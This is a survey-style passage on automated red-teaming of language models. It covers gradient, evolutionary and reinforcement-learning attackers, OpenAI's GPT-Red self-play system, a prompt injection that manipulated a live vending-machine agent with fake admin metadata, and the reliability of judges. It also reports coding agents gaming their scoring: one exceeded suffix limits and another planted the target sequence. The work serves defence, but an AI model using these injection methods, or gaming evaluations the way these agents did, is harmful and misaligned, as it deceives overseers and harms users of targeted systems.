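Mehrotra and colleagues found that TAP's attacks transfer at a similar rate to PAIR's. GCG transferred better than the table suggests when Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on 25 requests and two sizes of Vicuna at once. Their best suffix worked on 34.5 per cent of requests to an earlier version of GPT-4. They suspect that transfer to OpenAI's models was high because Vicuna's training data included ChatGPT's outputs. Searching for longer eventually made transfer worse, because the suffix became too specific to the models it was optimised on. No method in either comparison got more than about 2 per cent of its attacks past Claude 2, so a developer cannot count on attacks developed on a weak open model to find the flaws in a well-defended one.

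### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search, which needs no gradients, keeps a population of attacks, changes some of them at random, and selects the most successful. Early versions changed tokens without regard to meaning, and *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) notes that one such genetic algorithm produced unreadable text that a filter could probably block easily. A language model can make more sensible changes. Asked to alter the play about question 7, it might turn the teacher into an examiner, whereas a random token change would more likely misspell "teacher".

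Nasr and colleagues built a search of this kind for indirect prompt injections. Their program keeps several separate populations of attacks and, within these, uses a grid like Rainbow Teaming's but sorted by length and diversity. In each round, a language model receives some strong earlier attacks and some random ones, along with the target's responses, and writes eight new attacks. A second model scores each result from 1 to 10, so an attack that nearly worked gets partial credit.

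The researchers allowed 800 queries per scenario in simulated office and travel tasks. Without added defence, the search succeeded in every scenario against Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a median of 13 queries to the first success. It succeeded in 75 per cent of scenarios against GPT-5 Mini, with a median of 58 queries in those scenarios. Each query takes more computation than in PAIR, because the target is an agent that may take several actions before the outcome is clear.

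The attacks were mostly plausible text. One common type presented the injected task as something the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Such text is closer to PAIR's attacks than to GCG's suffixes, so it may transfer about as well as PAIR's attacks do. However, a search that fits its wording to one agent's tools could also produce attacks that work only on that agent.

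Most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and results varied widely between runs, so several short searches would probably find more successful inputs than one long search. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the choice of evolutionary algorithm matters much. The results presumably depend mostly on the language model that writes the mutations.

### Agents that write search algorithms

The details of the algorithm matter a great deal in gradient search, as the comparison with AutoPrompt showed. Researchers have published more than 30 variants and relatives of GCG. *Claudini* (2026) describes an attempt to automate this research with coding agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, which write programs that search for attacks rather than the attacks themselves. The researchers gave the agents a library of 33 existing methods with their results. The agent reads these, writes a new algorithm, runs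 it with a fixed amount of computing, checks the loss and tries again.

One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful query, and the researchers tested them on 40 others, with 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per attack, about as many as the GCG run worked out above. The best existing method got 47.5 per cent of the queries past the classifier, while the best algorithms from two independent runs of the agent got 75 and 80 per cent past it.

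A second experiment tested whether the algorithms were useful more generally. The agent had to make three small models produce random sequences of ten tokens, a task unrelated to safety. The researchers then used the resulting algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained to resist such attacks. The best ones succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82 per cent for the best existing method after automatic tuning. This transfer differs from that of PAIR's attacks because only the algorithm carried over, and it still needed the new model's weights to compute each suffix.

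The agents mostly combined parts of published methods and tuned the settings. Their few new ideas were ways to get a stalled search improving again. When Claude started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss on the random sequences was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full library. The researchers consider these results a lower bound on what agents can do, because their set-up made the agent run a complete attack to test each idea.

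The agents also exploited the scoring. Late in one run, Claude began lengthening the suffix beyond the limit and trying one random seed after another. This lowered the loss on the training query but did not help on separate test queries, which exposed the trick. GPT-5.5 put the sequence it was supposed to elicit into the starting input, which improved the score without improving the search, and the researchers had to tell the agent to stop.

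A better search algorithm appeals to a developer who wants training data because the research has to be done only once. The algorithm can then find more successful suffixes with the same amount of computing, but each suffix still needs its own search.

### Attackers that learn during the attack

PAIR and TAP learn only by adding text to the attacker model's prompt, which may not be enough. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with a 7-billion-parameter attacker and 120 attempts per request. Averaged over four target models and three ways of writing attacks, PAIR succeeded on about 14 per cent of requests and TAP on about 15 per cent. Drawing 120 independent attempts from the same attackers succeeded on 55.9 per cent. A small model may not learn much from a transcript of its own failures, and Chao and colleagues had mainly used a larger attacker, Mixtral 8x7B.

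Red-TTT changes the attacker's weights instead. The attacker writes eight attacks on one request and receives a reward for each, based mainly on a classifier's confidence that the reply fulfils the request. The reward also includes some credit for partial compliance and a penalty for attacks that drift off the subject. A training step then adjusts a small set of extra weights before the attacker writes the next eight attacks. The process runs for 15 rounds. Each training step also includes the two best attacks from earlier rounds so that the attacker does not lose them.

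A single success is enough to defeat the target, so the method rewards the best attempt more than a good average. In a batch of *n* attacks with rewards *r*, attack *i* receives the training weight

$$A_i=\frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta r_j}}-\frac{1}{n}.$$

A positive weight makes similar attacks more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The setting β rises from 1/3 in the first round to 5 in the last. Suppose one of eight attacks gets a reward of 3, another gets 2 and the rest get 0. In the first round, the top two get weights of about 0.13 and 0.06, so attacks like either one become more likely. With the last round's β, the weights would be about 0.87 and −0.12, so attacks like the second would become less likely even though its reward was well above average.

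With the same number of attempts (120), Red-TTT raised the average success rate from 55.9 to 72.4 per cent. It needs only text replies from the target, but the attacking model must have open weights. Its attacks also worked on other models at least as often as those from independent sampling.

However, part of the gain seems to come from learning what this particular classifier counts as a success, since it both supplied the reward and helped to decide the final score. When Hu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rejudge the results for the simplest of the three attackers, using the original classifier's instructions, the average gain fell from about 19 points to about 9. On one target, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Red-TTT's success rate fell from 47.5 to 7.5 per cent. Red-TTT still beat independent sampling on every target, but by much less than in the headline figures. The method is also sensitive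 to its settings. In tests on Llama 3, changing the number of rounds, the weighting formula or the reuse of earlier attacks often lowered the success rate from 66 to about 50 per cent, roughly the same as for independent attempts.

Red-TTT discards the extra weights after each request. An attacker that has learned over 120 attempts how to get the answer to question 7 starts from scratch on question 8, so the number of attempts needed to build a training set still grows with every request in it.

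## Training a model to attack: reinforcement learning and self-play

A developer can train one attacker model on thousands of requests and reuse it, whereas Red-TTT trains a new attacker for each request. Training the reusable model takes more work, but generating each new attack then takes much less. The model may also be effective on requests and target models not included in its training.

### How the training works

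In reinforcement learning the attacker model takes in a goal, puts out an attack, and earns a reward if the target fails. With the homework tutor as the target, one step might run as follows:

1. The attacker model receives a goal, such as getting the answer to question 7, and writes eight attacks.
2. The tutor replies to each of them.
3. A judge gives 1 to every attack that got the answer and 0 to the rest.
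4. A training step changes the attacker model's weights so that attacks like the successful ones become more probable.

A common algorithm for step 4 is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which compares each attack with the others on the same goal. If attack *i* has reward *r*<sub>*i*</sub>, and the group has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its training weight is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

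If one of the eight attacks works, it gets a weight of about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, there is nothing to compare, so the group has no effect on the model. If only one attack in 100 succeeds against a target, all eight would fail in about 92 per cent of groups, so a weak attacker learns very little from a well-defended target.

Partial credit helps the attacker model learn. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a judge that scores each reply between 0 and 1. A second score rates the attack itself for coherence, keeping to the goal and using the prescribed technique, so the attacker can improve even while the target refuses everything.

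Willingness to attack does not seem to give a model much skill at it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested several models from which researchers had removed the tendency to refuse. The best of them, a version of Qwen2.5-14B, succeeded on 55 per cent of requests from the HarmBench benchmark against GPT-4.1, in conversations of up to five turns. The ordinary version, which kept its safety training, succeeded on 60 per cent, and reinforcement learning raised that to 91 per cent.

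### Why reward alone causes mode collapse

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, trace the mode collapse that Perez and colleagues had observed to the training objective, which is usually

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here π is the attacker model, *R*(*y*) is the reward for the target's reply *y*, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the attacker model before training. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attacker model has moved from π<sub>ref</sub>, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized.

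Suppose plays get the answer out of the tutor 60 per cent of the time and poems 50 per cent. Without the second term, the best possible attacker writes only plays, because every poem lowers the average reward, even though poems would show the developer another weakness. If the two worked equally well, the objective still would not reward the model for keeping both, and training would tend to reinforce whichever it found first. A hundredth successful play would also get the same reward as the first.

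A higher β keeps more variety, at a price that follows from the formula. The attacker that maximises it writes attack *x* with probability

$$\pi^*(x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta},$$

where *R*(*x*) is the attack's average reward. If the starting model is equally likely to write plays and poems, a β of 0.02 gives 148 plays for every poem, while a β of 0.2 gives fewer than two. But the higher β also weakens the preference for attacks that work. A play then gains only a factor of 20 over an attack that always fails. If the starting model writes 1,000 useless attacks for every play, the trained one will still write about 50. Hong and colleagues found the same trade-off in practice: a heavier penalty made the attacks more varied and much less effective.

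### Rewarding novelty

Hong and colleagues therefore added a reward for attacks that differ from earlier ones. They kept every attack the model wrote during training and compared each new one with this history, both by counting shared word sequences and by comparing sentence embeddings. They also rewarded randomness in the model's choice of words.

After the attacker model has written 40 plays, another play gets little novelty bonus, so a poem may get a higher total reward even though it works less often. Once the model has written many poems, they lose their novelty bonus too, and it has to try something else.

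In the first experiment, the attacker and the target were both GPT-2 models with 137 million parameters. The attacker added a few words to the opening of a film review, and succeeded if the target continued with something toxic. The novelty rewards produced about as many successes as ordinary reinforcement learning, with much more variety. Against models that follow instructions, they increased both the number of successes and their variety. The method also drew toxic replies from Llama 2, which had extensive safety training.

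Two simpler ways to make attacks more varied were less effective. Casper and colleagues had rewarded variety in the target's *replies*, but an attacker model can earn that reward by repeating old attacks that happen to draw varied replies. Making the attacker's word choice more random added little coverage, because a small set of very different attacks can score well for diversity and still leave out most of the attacks that work.

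*DiveR-CT* (2024), which proposes another method that rewards novelty, reports that rewards based on past attacks encourage variety at first but become less effective as training goes on. One likely reason is that, as past attacks accumulate, almost every short sequence of words in a new attack has already appeared in one of them, which makes new ideas harder to tell from old ones.

### Separating the goal from the attack

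An attacker model trained with a novelty reward has to find both what to ask for and how to ask for it. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) separated these tasks by having a language model write many goals, each with its own test of success. For example, one harmless goal for a prompt injection is to make an assistant urge the user to exercise every day. To test for success, another model judges, yes or no, whether the reply does this.

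For jailbreaks, the researchers converted an existing collection of human attacks into goals and tests. These attacks rarely worked unchanged, but they covered many subjects. The attacker model received a goal and a simple example of an attack, and its reward was the probability that the judge answered yes. For jailbreaks, the researchers averaged this with the score from a general moderation model and added a reward for staying fairly close to the example.

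This prevents one kind of collapse, in which the attacker model pursues only the easiest goal. A general reward for harmful replies would have allowed that. Here, a model that has learned to extract homework answers gets no reward when the goal is another pupil's marks, so it has to cover all the goals on the list. The separate tests also make it possible to train on indirect prompt injections, where no single classifier could recognise everything an attacker might want.

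However, Beutel and colleagues found that their model still used only a few tactics. For example, it could write a play about the homework and another about the marks. They therefore had it write several attacks in a row for the same goal, showing it its earlier attempts each time and rewarding attacks that both succeeded and differed from those attempts. Their measure of difference focuses on style and tactics, because a general comparison of texts might treat the two plays as different just because their subjects differ. They report that the attacks were highly effective and considerably more diverse than those of earlier methods, but acknowledge that diversity is hard to define.

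### Sampling in proportion to reward

A third remedy changes the attacker's training objective. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, learn to produce each possible output with a probability proportional to its reward, so a slightly better attack doesn't crowd out the others. If plays work 60 per cent of the time and poems 50 per cent, and there are equally many possible plays and poems, the attacker writes six plays for every five poems.

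In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) applied this approach, which Lee and colleagues had introduced for red teaming, to attacks in English and Turkish. They first fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion parameters on existing attacks, then trained it as a GFlowNet against Google's Gemma 3 4B, and finally fine-tuned it on its own most successful attacks. The last two stages raised the attack success rate from 8 to 79 per cent. The average similarity between attacks fell from 0.62 to 0.54, so they became more varied, though they were still fairly alike.

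The English attacks worked about as well on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, but the Turkish attacks succeeded much less often. Ozcam and colleagues attribute the drop to the Turkish attacks being less varied. The study is small, and most of the attacks they print are undisguised harmful requests, so the success rates partly measure how often a small model fails to refuse such requests.

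Proportional sampling also depends on the attacker model first finding a type of attack. *DiveR-CT* calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. A model cannot generate poems in the right proportion until it has written one that works, and nothing in the method encourages it to search for one. The initial fine-tuning on existing attacks presumably helps, but it makes the method depend on a list of known attacks again. Novelty rewards do encourage the search, but they also lead to some attacks that are merely unusual.

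### Goals absent from training

A developer would like to describe a new danger in a sentence and get attacks for it without further training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) tested how far this is possible. They took goals from garak, an open-source program that scans language models for weaknesses, and kept some out of training. For each goal, a large language model wrote specific examples, ways of disguising the request, and a rubric for judging success. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on 36,220 prompts built from these. An attack received a reward of 1 if it worked, 0 if it failed, and −0.2 if it was not in the required format.

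| Version of Qwen3-8B | Goals used in training | Held-out goals |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 33.9% | 20.9% |
| Best on the validation set | 85.0% | 29.4% |
| Best of those trained against another copy of Qwen3-8B | – | 37.8% |

The columns are not directly comparable because a language model scored the attacks on the training goals, while garak's detectors, which mostly look for fixed patterns, scored the rest. Within each column, though, training added 51 points on the training goals and only 8 to 17 on the held-out goals. Some of the skill carries over, but the model mainly learned to pursue the goals it was trained on. Success on some held-out goals peaked before training ended and then declined, which also suggests overfitting.

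The automatic descriptions also caused failures. On some held-out goals, every version scored zero because the language model had rewritten the goal so freely that the attacks targeted something the detector did not check for.

The trained model's successful attacks were slightly less varied than the untrained model's. A diversity reward sometimes improved both variety and success on new goals, but it also made training less stable, and some runs collapsed. In earlier trials with one goal and one garak detector, the attacker model more often learned to satisfy the detector without a real success. Using many goals and rubrics seems to have discouraged this.

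### GPT-Red's threat model and query tool

The attackers described so far mostly train against a fixed target. In self-play, the target also learns to defend itself, so an attack that works early in training may fail later. OpenAI used self-play on a far larger scale to build GPT-Red, which it announced in July 2026.

GPT-Red writes mainly prompt injections. In its standard threat model, it can change either one tool response or a set of files without special privileges that the defender will read during a task. In the earlier bread recipe example, it could edit the recipe page but not the search tool or the user's standing instructions to the assistant. It usually receives the user's latest message and the original text it will alter. Its training goals include getting the defender to send out simulated private data, run untrusted code or delete a directory.

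GPT-Red may also query the defender a limited number of times. OpenAI calls this black-box access because GPT-Red never sees the defender's weights. It still has more access than a member of the public, since it sometimes sees everything the defender did after reading the attack, and often the probabilities of the defender's tokens.

To query the defender, GPT-Red writes a draft attack to a file and passes the file's location to a tool, which inserts the draft in the designated place, runs the defender and returns the defender's actions, often with token probabilities and judges' comments. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again, or write code that tests many drafts at once. In one published example, the defender's task was to name the first European car brand in a message. GPT-Red ran five versions of an attack five times each, found four that worked every time, and submitted one of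 them.

OpenAI tested the value of such a tool by giving it to an ordinary model without refusal training and comparing the results with independent attempts by the same model. Successive revision worked better than independent attempts for the same number of queries, and its lead grew as that number rose. Hu and colleagues had found the opposite with PAIR and TAP, but OpenAI's model was presumably much more capable than their small attacker, and OpenAI's tool returned much more information.

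### Seven steps of self-play

Both sides start as models that can already reason step by step. Each round of training then has seven steps, here with the bread recipe as the task:

1. The training program draws an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one of several defenders. In this one, a user has asked for a summary of the recipe.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually a tool call, and what the attack should achieve, such as praise for one brand of flour. It passes this to GPT-Red with the information that the threat model allows.
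3. GPT-Red tries out drafts on the defender and submits one. The program discards the trial runs.
4. Automatic checks test whether the attack and the environment are legitimate. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. The program inserts the attack into the recipe page, and the defender continues its task from there.
6. Each side receives its reward. GPT-Red's depends on whether the summary praises the flour, while the defender has to resist the attack and also finish the summary.
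7. A reinforcement learning step updates both models.

In step 6, the defender's reward usually depends on completing the user's task as well as resisting the attack, so it isn't the exact opposite of the attacker's reward. A defender that refused to read any web page would defeat every injection but still fail, because it couldn't give the user a summary.

OpenAI made most of the environments by converting tasks it already used to train its models' ordinary abilities. Each task has a request, a set of tools and a way to check the result. To convert a task, OpenAI interrupts it at a suitable point, lets the attacker control one piece of text and adds an attack goal. OpenAI did this for web browsing, email and calendar services, calls to developers' own functions, and programming. As its models learn new kinds of tasks, OpenAI can convert those into training for GPT-Red in the same way.

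Other environments needed their own design:

- For direct prompt injections, a system or developer message lays down rules that a program can usually check, such as never revealing a PIN. GPT-Red writes a message with lower authority and tries to get the defender to break them.
- For attacks through images, GPT-Red uses an image generator to alter part of a screenshot or replace a document. A replacement has to preserve the facts that the defender needs for its task.
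- For jailbreaks, GPT-Red steers a harmless conversation towards forbidden help, over one turn or several. A rubric measures how close the reply comes to the most harmful answer possible, which gives partial credit.

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and trained in all these environments against earlier models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI mixed in ordinary training tasks to preserve abilities such as following instructions. It says the training used roughly as much computing as reinforcement learning for a recent production model in the GPT-5 series, and calls this the largest documented safety training run. It gives no absolute figure, so outsiders cannot calculate the cost per attack.

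### What the self-play experiments found

OpenAI ran smaller experiments to find out which parts of the method matter. In one, it trained defenders on direct prompt injections from three attackers: a fixed model that only followed a prompt, the same kind of model with the query tool, and one trained by self-play. The defender facing the self-play attacker improved fastest and was the most robust on held-out tests.

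During self-play, the attack success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist one strategy, then rose again when the attacker found another. The attacker began with crude orders to ignore earlier instructions. Its later attacks included what OpenAI calls a fake chain of thought, in which the injected text imitates a reasoning model's notes to itself. The defender may then treat the attacker's conclusion as its own and act on it.

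OpenAI tested whether an attacker that keeps adapting to the latest defender forgets how to beat earlier ones by pitting saved versions of both against each other. Later attackers did better against almost every version of the defender. Attackers trained against a fixed defender became good at beating it but did worse against others, and were more likely to collapse into a few strategies.

Self-play alone did not prevent mode collapse. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks even though the defender was training too. Using several defenders with different strengths reduced the problem, because no single attack beat them all. In one such run, an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine frozen defenders. OpenAI then took the attacks that had worked on each defender and tried them on the other eight. Many failed to transfer, which OpenAI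 takes as evidence that GPT-Red had learned to find each model's particular weaknesses.

That reading is plausible, but it shows only that the attacks varied between defenders. The attacker could still have repeated a single attack against any one of the nine. Poor transfer is also a disadvantage for the developer, who wants to use the attacks on a new model outside the nine.

### GPT-Red against people, agents and a vending machine

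OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers against GPT-5.1, using scenarios from a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection. The scenarios all differed from GPT-Red's training environments. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of them and the human attackers in 13 per cent.

Part of this advantage comes from access to the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without querying the target. With the query tool, it did much better, though still not as well as GPT-Red. OpenAI explicitly does not claim that GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may find situations or classes of attack that it would never come up with.

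Another test set ten tasks that required stealing data from a programming agent based on GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each made three runs and could apply what they learned on one task to the next. They progressed at a similar rate on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. The extra training therefore seems to matter most on tasks that are too hard for a model without it.

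The vending machine was the only one of these targets in real use. An AI agent called Vendy, from Andon Labs, runs the machine in OpenAI's office. It talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three objectives: cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red achieved all three on the real machine. Its attack included fake metadata that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

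This shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live system. It is a single case, however, and the simulation closely matched the real agent. An outside attacker would have had to build a simulation or practise on the live system, where somebody might notice.

### The limits of the evidence on GPT-Red

OpenAI says that GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn attacks, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports weaknesses in the first two areas and notes that human attackers would have little trouble with back-and-forth conversations. The results therefore support the method mainly for single prompt injections in text. It is unclear whether the method would do as well on jailbreaks, where success is harder to define.

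The fake chain of thought is OpenAI's main example of a new attack discovered by GPT-Red. After MIT Technology Review published its article, researchers unconnected to OpenAI said they had developed a very similar attack at about the same time, as part of a winning entry in a competition that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI maintains that GPT-Red found its version before the researchers first described theirs, and has acknowledged their work in its paper. Since people could find the attack too, GPT-Red's advantage may lie more in persistence than in finding new attacks. One of its creators told MIT Technology Review that it is very good at working out which version of an attack is most effective. OpenAI also gives it attacks that people have invented and asks for all the variations.

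OpenAI produced almost all of these results itself. It chose the tests, ran them partly on internal copies of public benchmarks, and does not intend to release GPT-Red, so outside researchers cannot reproduce the results. Jessica Ji, a security analyst at Georgetown University, told MIT Technology Review that the results looked very promising and that human expertise would still be very important. OpenAI has since used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which resists far more of them than earlier models do.

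### Smaller self-play systems

Academic and industrial researchers have published more details of systems that use much smaller models. An early one, *SEAS* (2024), improved an attacker and a target over three rounds, using data that the models generated themselves. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, in which a single model alternates between attacker and target. AdvGame, by Paulus and colleagues, uses separate models and trains them on comparisons between better and worse outputs. AdvGRPO, by Bullwinkel and colleagues, also uses separate models but trains both with GRPO.

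In AdvGRPO, the attacker first trains alone against GPT-4.1. Then the attacker and defender take turns, each training for ten steps while the other stays fixed. The attacker's head start matters because fending off a weak attack is easier than inventing a strong one. If both start untrained, the defender soon wins nearly every time and has little left to learn from. The defender also trains on harmless requests, with a reward for helpful answers, to prevent over-refusal.

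The table compares the resulting defenders, all based on Qwen2.5-7B. The first three columns of figures show the attack success rate on public test sets. One of these, DAN, is a collection of jailbreaks from the internet. The last column shows how many harmless requests the model answered on XSTest, which uses requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | XSTest, answered |
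|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

AdvGame resisted the most attacks but refused nearly a fifth of the harmless XSTest requests. AdvGRPO kept the model more helpful on that test, but more attacks succeeded. On the harmless but disguised requests in WildJailbreak, AdvGame answered 94.4 per cent, compared with 88.8 per cent for AdvGRPO with the larger attacker. The larger attacker produced the more robust defender, which fits OpenAI's view that better attackers are more useful for training. Self-RedTeam improved least, but it also used a different training algorithm, so it is impossible to tell from the table whether the shared model was the reason.

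AdvGRPO's attacker still showed mode collapse, using only a narrow set of framings. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods that keep the choice of words random. One increased variety slightly but was hard to tune. The other kept the wording random but didn't change the dominant strategy, since a model can tell the same story in many different words. They suspect that this narrowness explains the defender's weakness on DAN, and suggest rewarding new strategies directly, similar to what Beutel and colleagues had done.

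In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much different remedies contribute. Their system trains an attacker, a defender and a judge in turn. The attacker starts from 200 forbidden requests and nine techniques, and it attacks several other models as well as the defender. It loses reward for attacks that resemble its earlier successes, according to the two similarity measures that Hong and colleagues used. The researchers then tested versions without this penalty, without training the other two models, and without either.

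| Attacker's training | Diversity (0 to 1) | Success, Nemotron Nano 8B | Success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full system | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| No similarity penalty | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Defender and judge not trained | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The last attacker had collapsed almost completely, repeating fixed templates, yet it had the highest success rate against the weaker target. A developer who looked only at that column would have chosen the worst attacker for building a training set. Its failure shows only in the diversity score and in the results on Llama 3.1, a better-defended model. (The text of the paper gives 2.8 per cent for the last figure, where its table has 0.2.)

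In this experiment, training the defender and judge did more to keep the attacks varied than the similarity penalty did. That seems to conflict with OpenAI's early runs and with AdvGRPO, where attackers collapsed even though the defender kept learning. The difference may be that TriPlay-RL's attacker also faced several additional models, but those apparently remained when the researchers stopped training the defender and judge, and the attacker still collapsed. To stay varied, an attacker may need both a changing defender and a range of different targets, which is roughly what OpenAI settled on for GPT-Red.

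TriPlay-RL's third model is a judge that is trained alongside the attacker and defender, whereas the other methods keep their judge fixed. As the attacker and defender change, a fixed judge may become less reliable at assessing their exchanges. Tan and colleagues therefore keep training the judge on new exchanges, which are labelled by a vote among several other models. The judge sorts replies into unsafe answers, plain refusals and safe, helpful answers. The 14-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on the test set rose from 97.0 to 98.2 per cent, while the 4-billion-parameter judge's rose from 48.2 to only 56.2 per cent. Tan and colleagues warn that a closed loop can amplify the judge's errors from one round to the next.

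## Deciding which generated attacks count

A generated attack belongs in a training set only if it is valid and successful. It is valid if a real attacker could have put the text where it appears and it still pursues the seed request. It is successful if the target model's reply did the harm the attack was meant to cause. In the bread recipe example, an attacker model could rewrite the user's own message to ask for praise of the flour. That attack would succeed every time, but it is invalid because the real attacker can only edit a web page. A line hidden in the recipe page is valid, but the attack has failed if the summary names the flour only because the original recipe did.

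### How errors get into training

The attacker model and the target model both learn from the verdicts on which attacks count, so a wrong verdict reinforces the wrong behavior in at least one of them.

| Error | What the attacker model learns | What the target model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting an invalid attack | To break the rules of the test | To resist something that can't happen, perhaps by distrusting its user |
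| Rejecting a valid attack | To avoid a real kind of attack | Nothing about that attack |
| Counting a failure as a success | To trigger the judge's mistake | To avoid a harmless reply, which leads to over-refusal |
| Counting a success as a failure | To abandon an attack that works | To give the harmful reply again |

In reinforcement learning, these errors do more damage than random noise would, because an attacker model that happens to trigger a judge's mistake earns a reward for triggering it again.

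### GPT-Red's checks

OpenAI enforces much of GPT-Red's threat model by inserting each attack at a point fixed beforehand, such as the body of one email. In some cases the attack must also match the format that a tool normally returns, or stay within a maximum length. Programs and language models check whether attacks follow these rules, and an invalid attack receives no reward even if it works.

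Jailbreaks go through two more filters. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. For example, if a pupil pastes in the answer key in Welsh and asks for it in English, the tutor reveals no new answers, but a judge that saw only the reply would count the attack as a complete success. The other filter rejects attacks that do not resemble a plausible conversation with a user. This keeps the attacker model from drifting into gibberish that scores well, but it also excludes gibberish that real attackers could send. The suffixes that GCG finds would presumably fail this filter.

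OpenAI reports that it inspected its checks of the threat model and found them highly effective. It gives no error rates.

### Ambiguous rules and gullible graders

Attacker models also found gaps between what a rule meant and what the grader tested. In one of OpenAI's environments, the system message banned emojis and similar symbols. An attacker model won by requesting a reply in a language whose script the checking program counted as banned symbols, though most people wouldn't object to such a reply. OpenAI says such tricks are common. It also used a collection of them as one of its tests for GPT-5.6, so a better score on that test may partly reflect the model learning to apply ambiguous rules the way the grader does.

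The car-brand attack described in the previous section worked similarly. The defender's rules referred to "the attacker's message", and GPT-Red labelled part of its own message as something else, so people could reasonably disagree about whether the defender broke the rule.

Nasr and colleagues met the same problem when they attacked StruQ, a defence that trains a model to ignore instructions placed in its data. Their attacker model could choose both the phrase that the target was supposed to produce and the text around it, and it scored higher when the phrase became more probable. It learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition, which raised the score but revealed almost nothing about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all their attacks by hand. The automatic check also sometimes failed in their competition for human attackers,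 where human judges ruled on appeals. A developer with a million generated attacks can check only a small sample by hand.

### Why rare successes make a judge less reliable

Suppose an attacker model makes 10,000 attempts, of which 1 per cent succeed. The judge correctly flags 95 per cent of the successes and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the failures. It therefore flags 95 successes and 198 failures, so 68 per cent of the 293 flagged attempts are failures.

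In general, if a share *p* of attempts succeeds, and the judge flags a share *s* of successes and a share *f* of failures, the proportion of flagged attempts that are real successes, called the precision, is

$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}.$$

The same judge therefore does worse as the target model improves:

| True success rate | Attempts flagged, of 10,000 | Share of flags that are false |
|---:|---:|---:|
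| 50% | 4,850 | 2% |
| 10% | 1,130 | 16% |
| 1% | 293 | 68% |
| 0.1% | 209 | 95% |

The target becomes ten times as robust between the last two rows, but the measured attack success rate falls only from 2.9 to 2.1 per cent. A developer might conclude that training had stopped working. If the developer used the flagged attempts in the next round of training without checking them first, nearly all of them would train the model to avoid replies that were already harmless.

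A false positive rate of 2 per cent may also be optimistic. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which uses a judge both to guide its attacker and to decide the final result, compared automated judges with two human annotators on 300 conversations. It estimates a false positive rate of about 12 per cent and a false negative rate of about 15 per cent. At those rates, 93 per cent of the flags in the example would be false. These errors would cancel out in the overall success rate only if about 44 per cent of attempts truly succeeded.

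Judges also err in different directions. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, found that Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, marked many harmless answers as unsafe. A GPT judge raised far fewer false alarms but agreed less with people overall. *MetaBreak* (2025) describes successful attacks that a judge missed because the target gave harmful content first and then switched to a refusal or moral advice. The judge seems to have given too much weight to the ending.

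### Repeated attempts and extra judges

Evaluations often count a request as broken as soon as the judge flags one reply, so each additional attempt adds another chance of a false positive. If a judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of failed attempts and its errors are independent, it has an 87 per cent chance of flagging at least one of 100 failed attempts.

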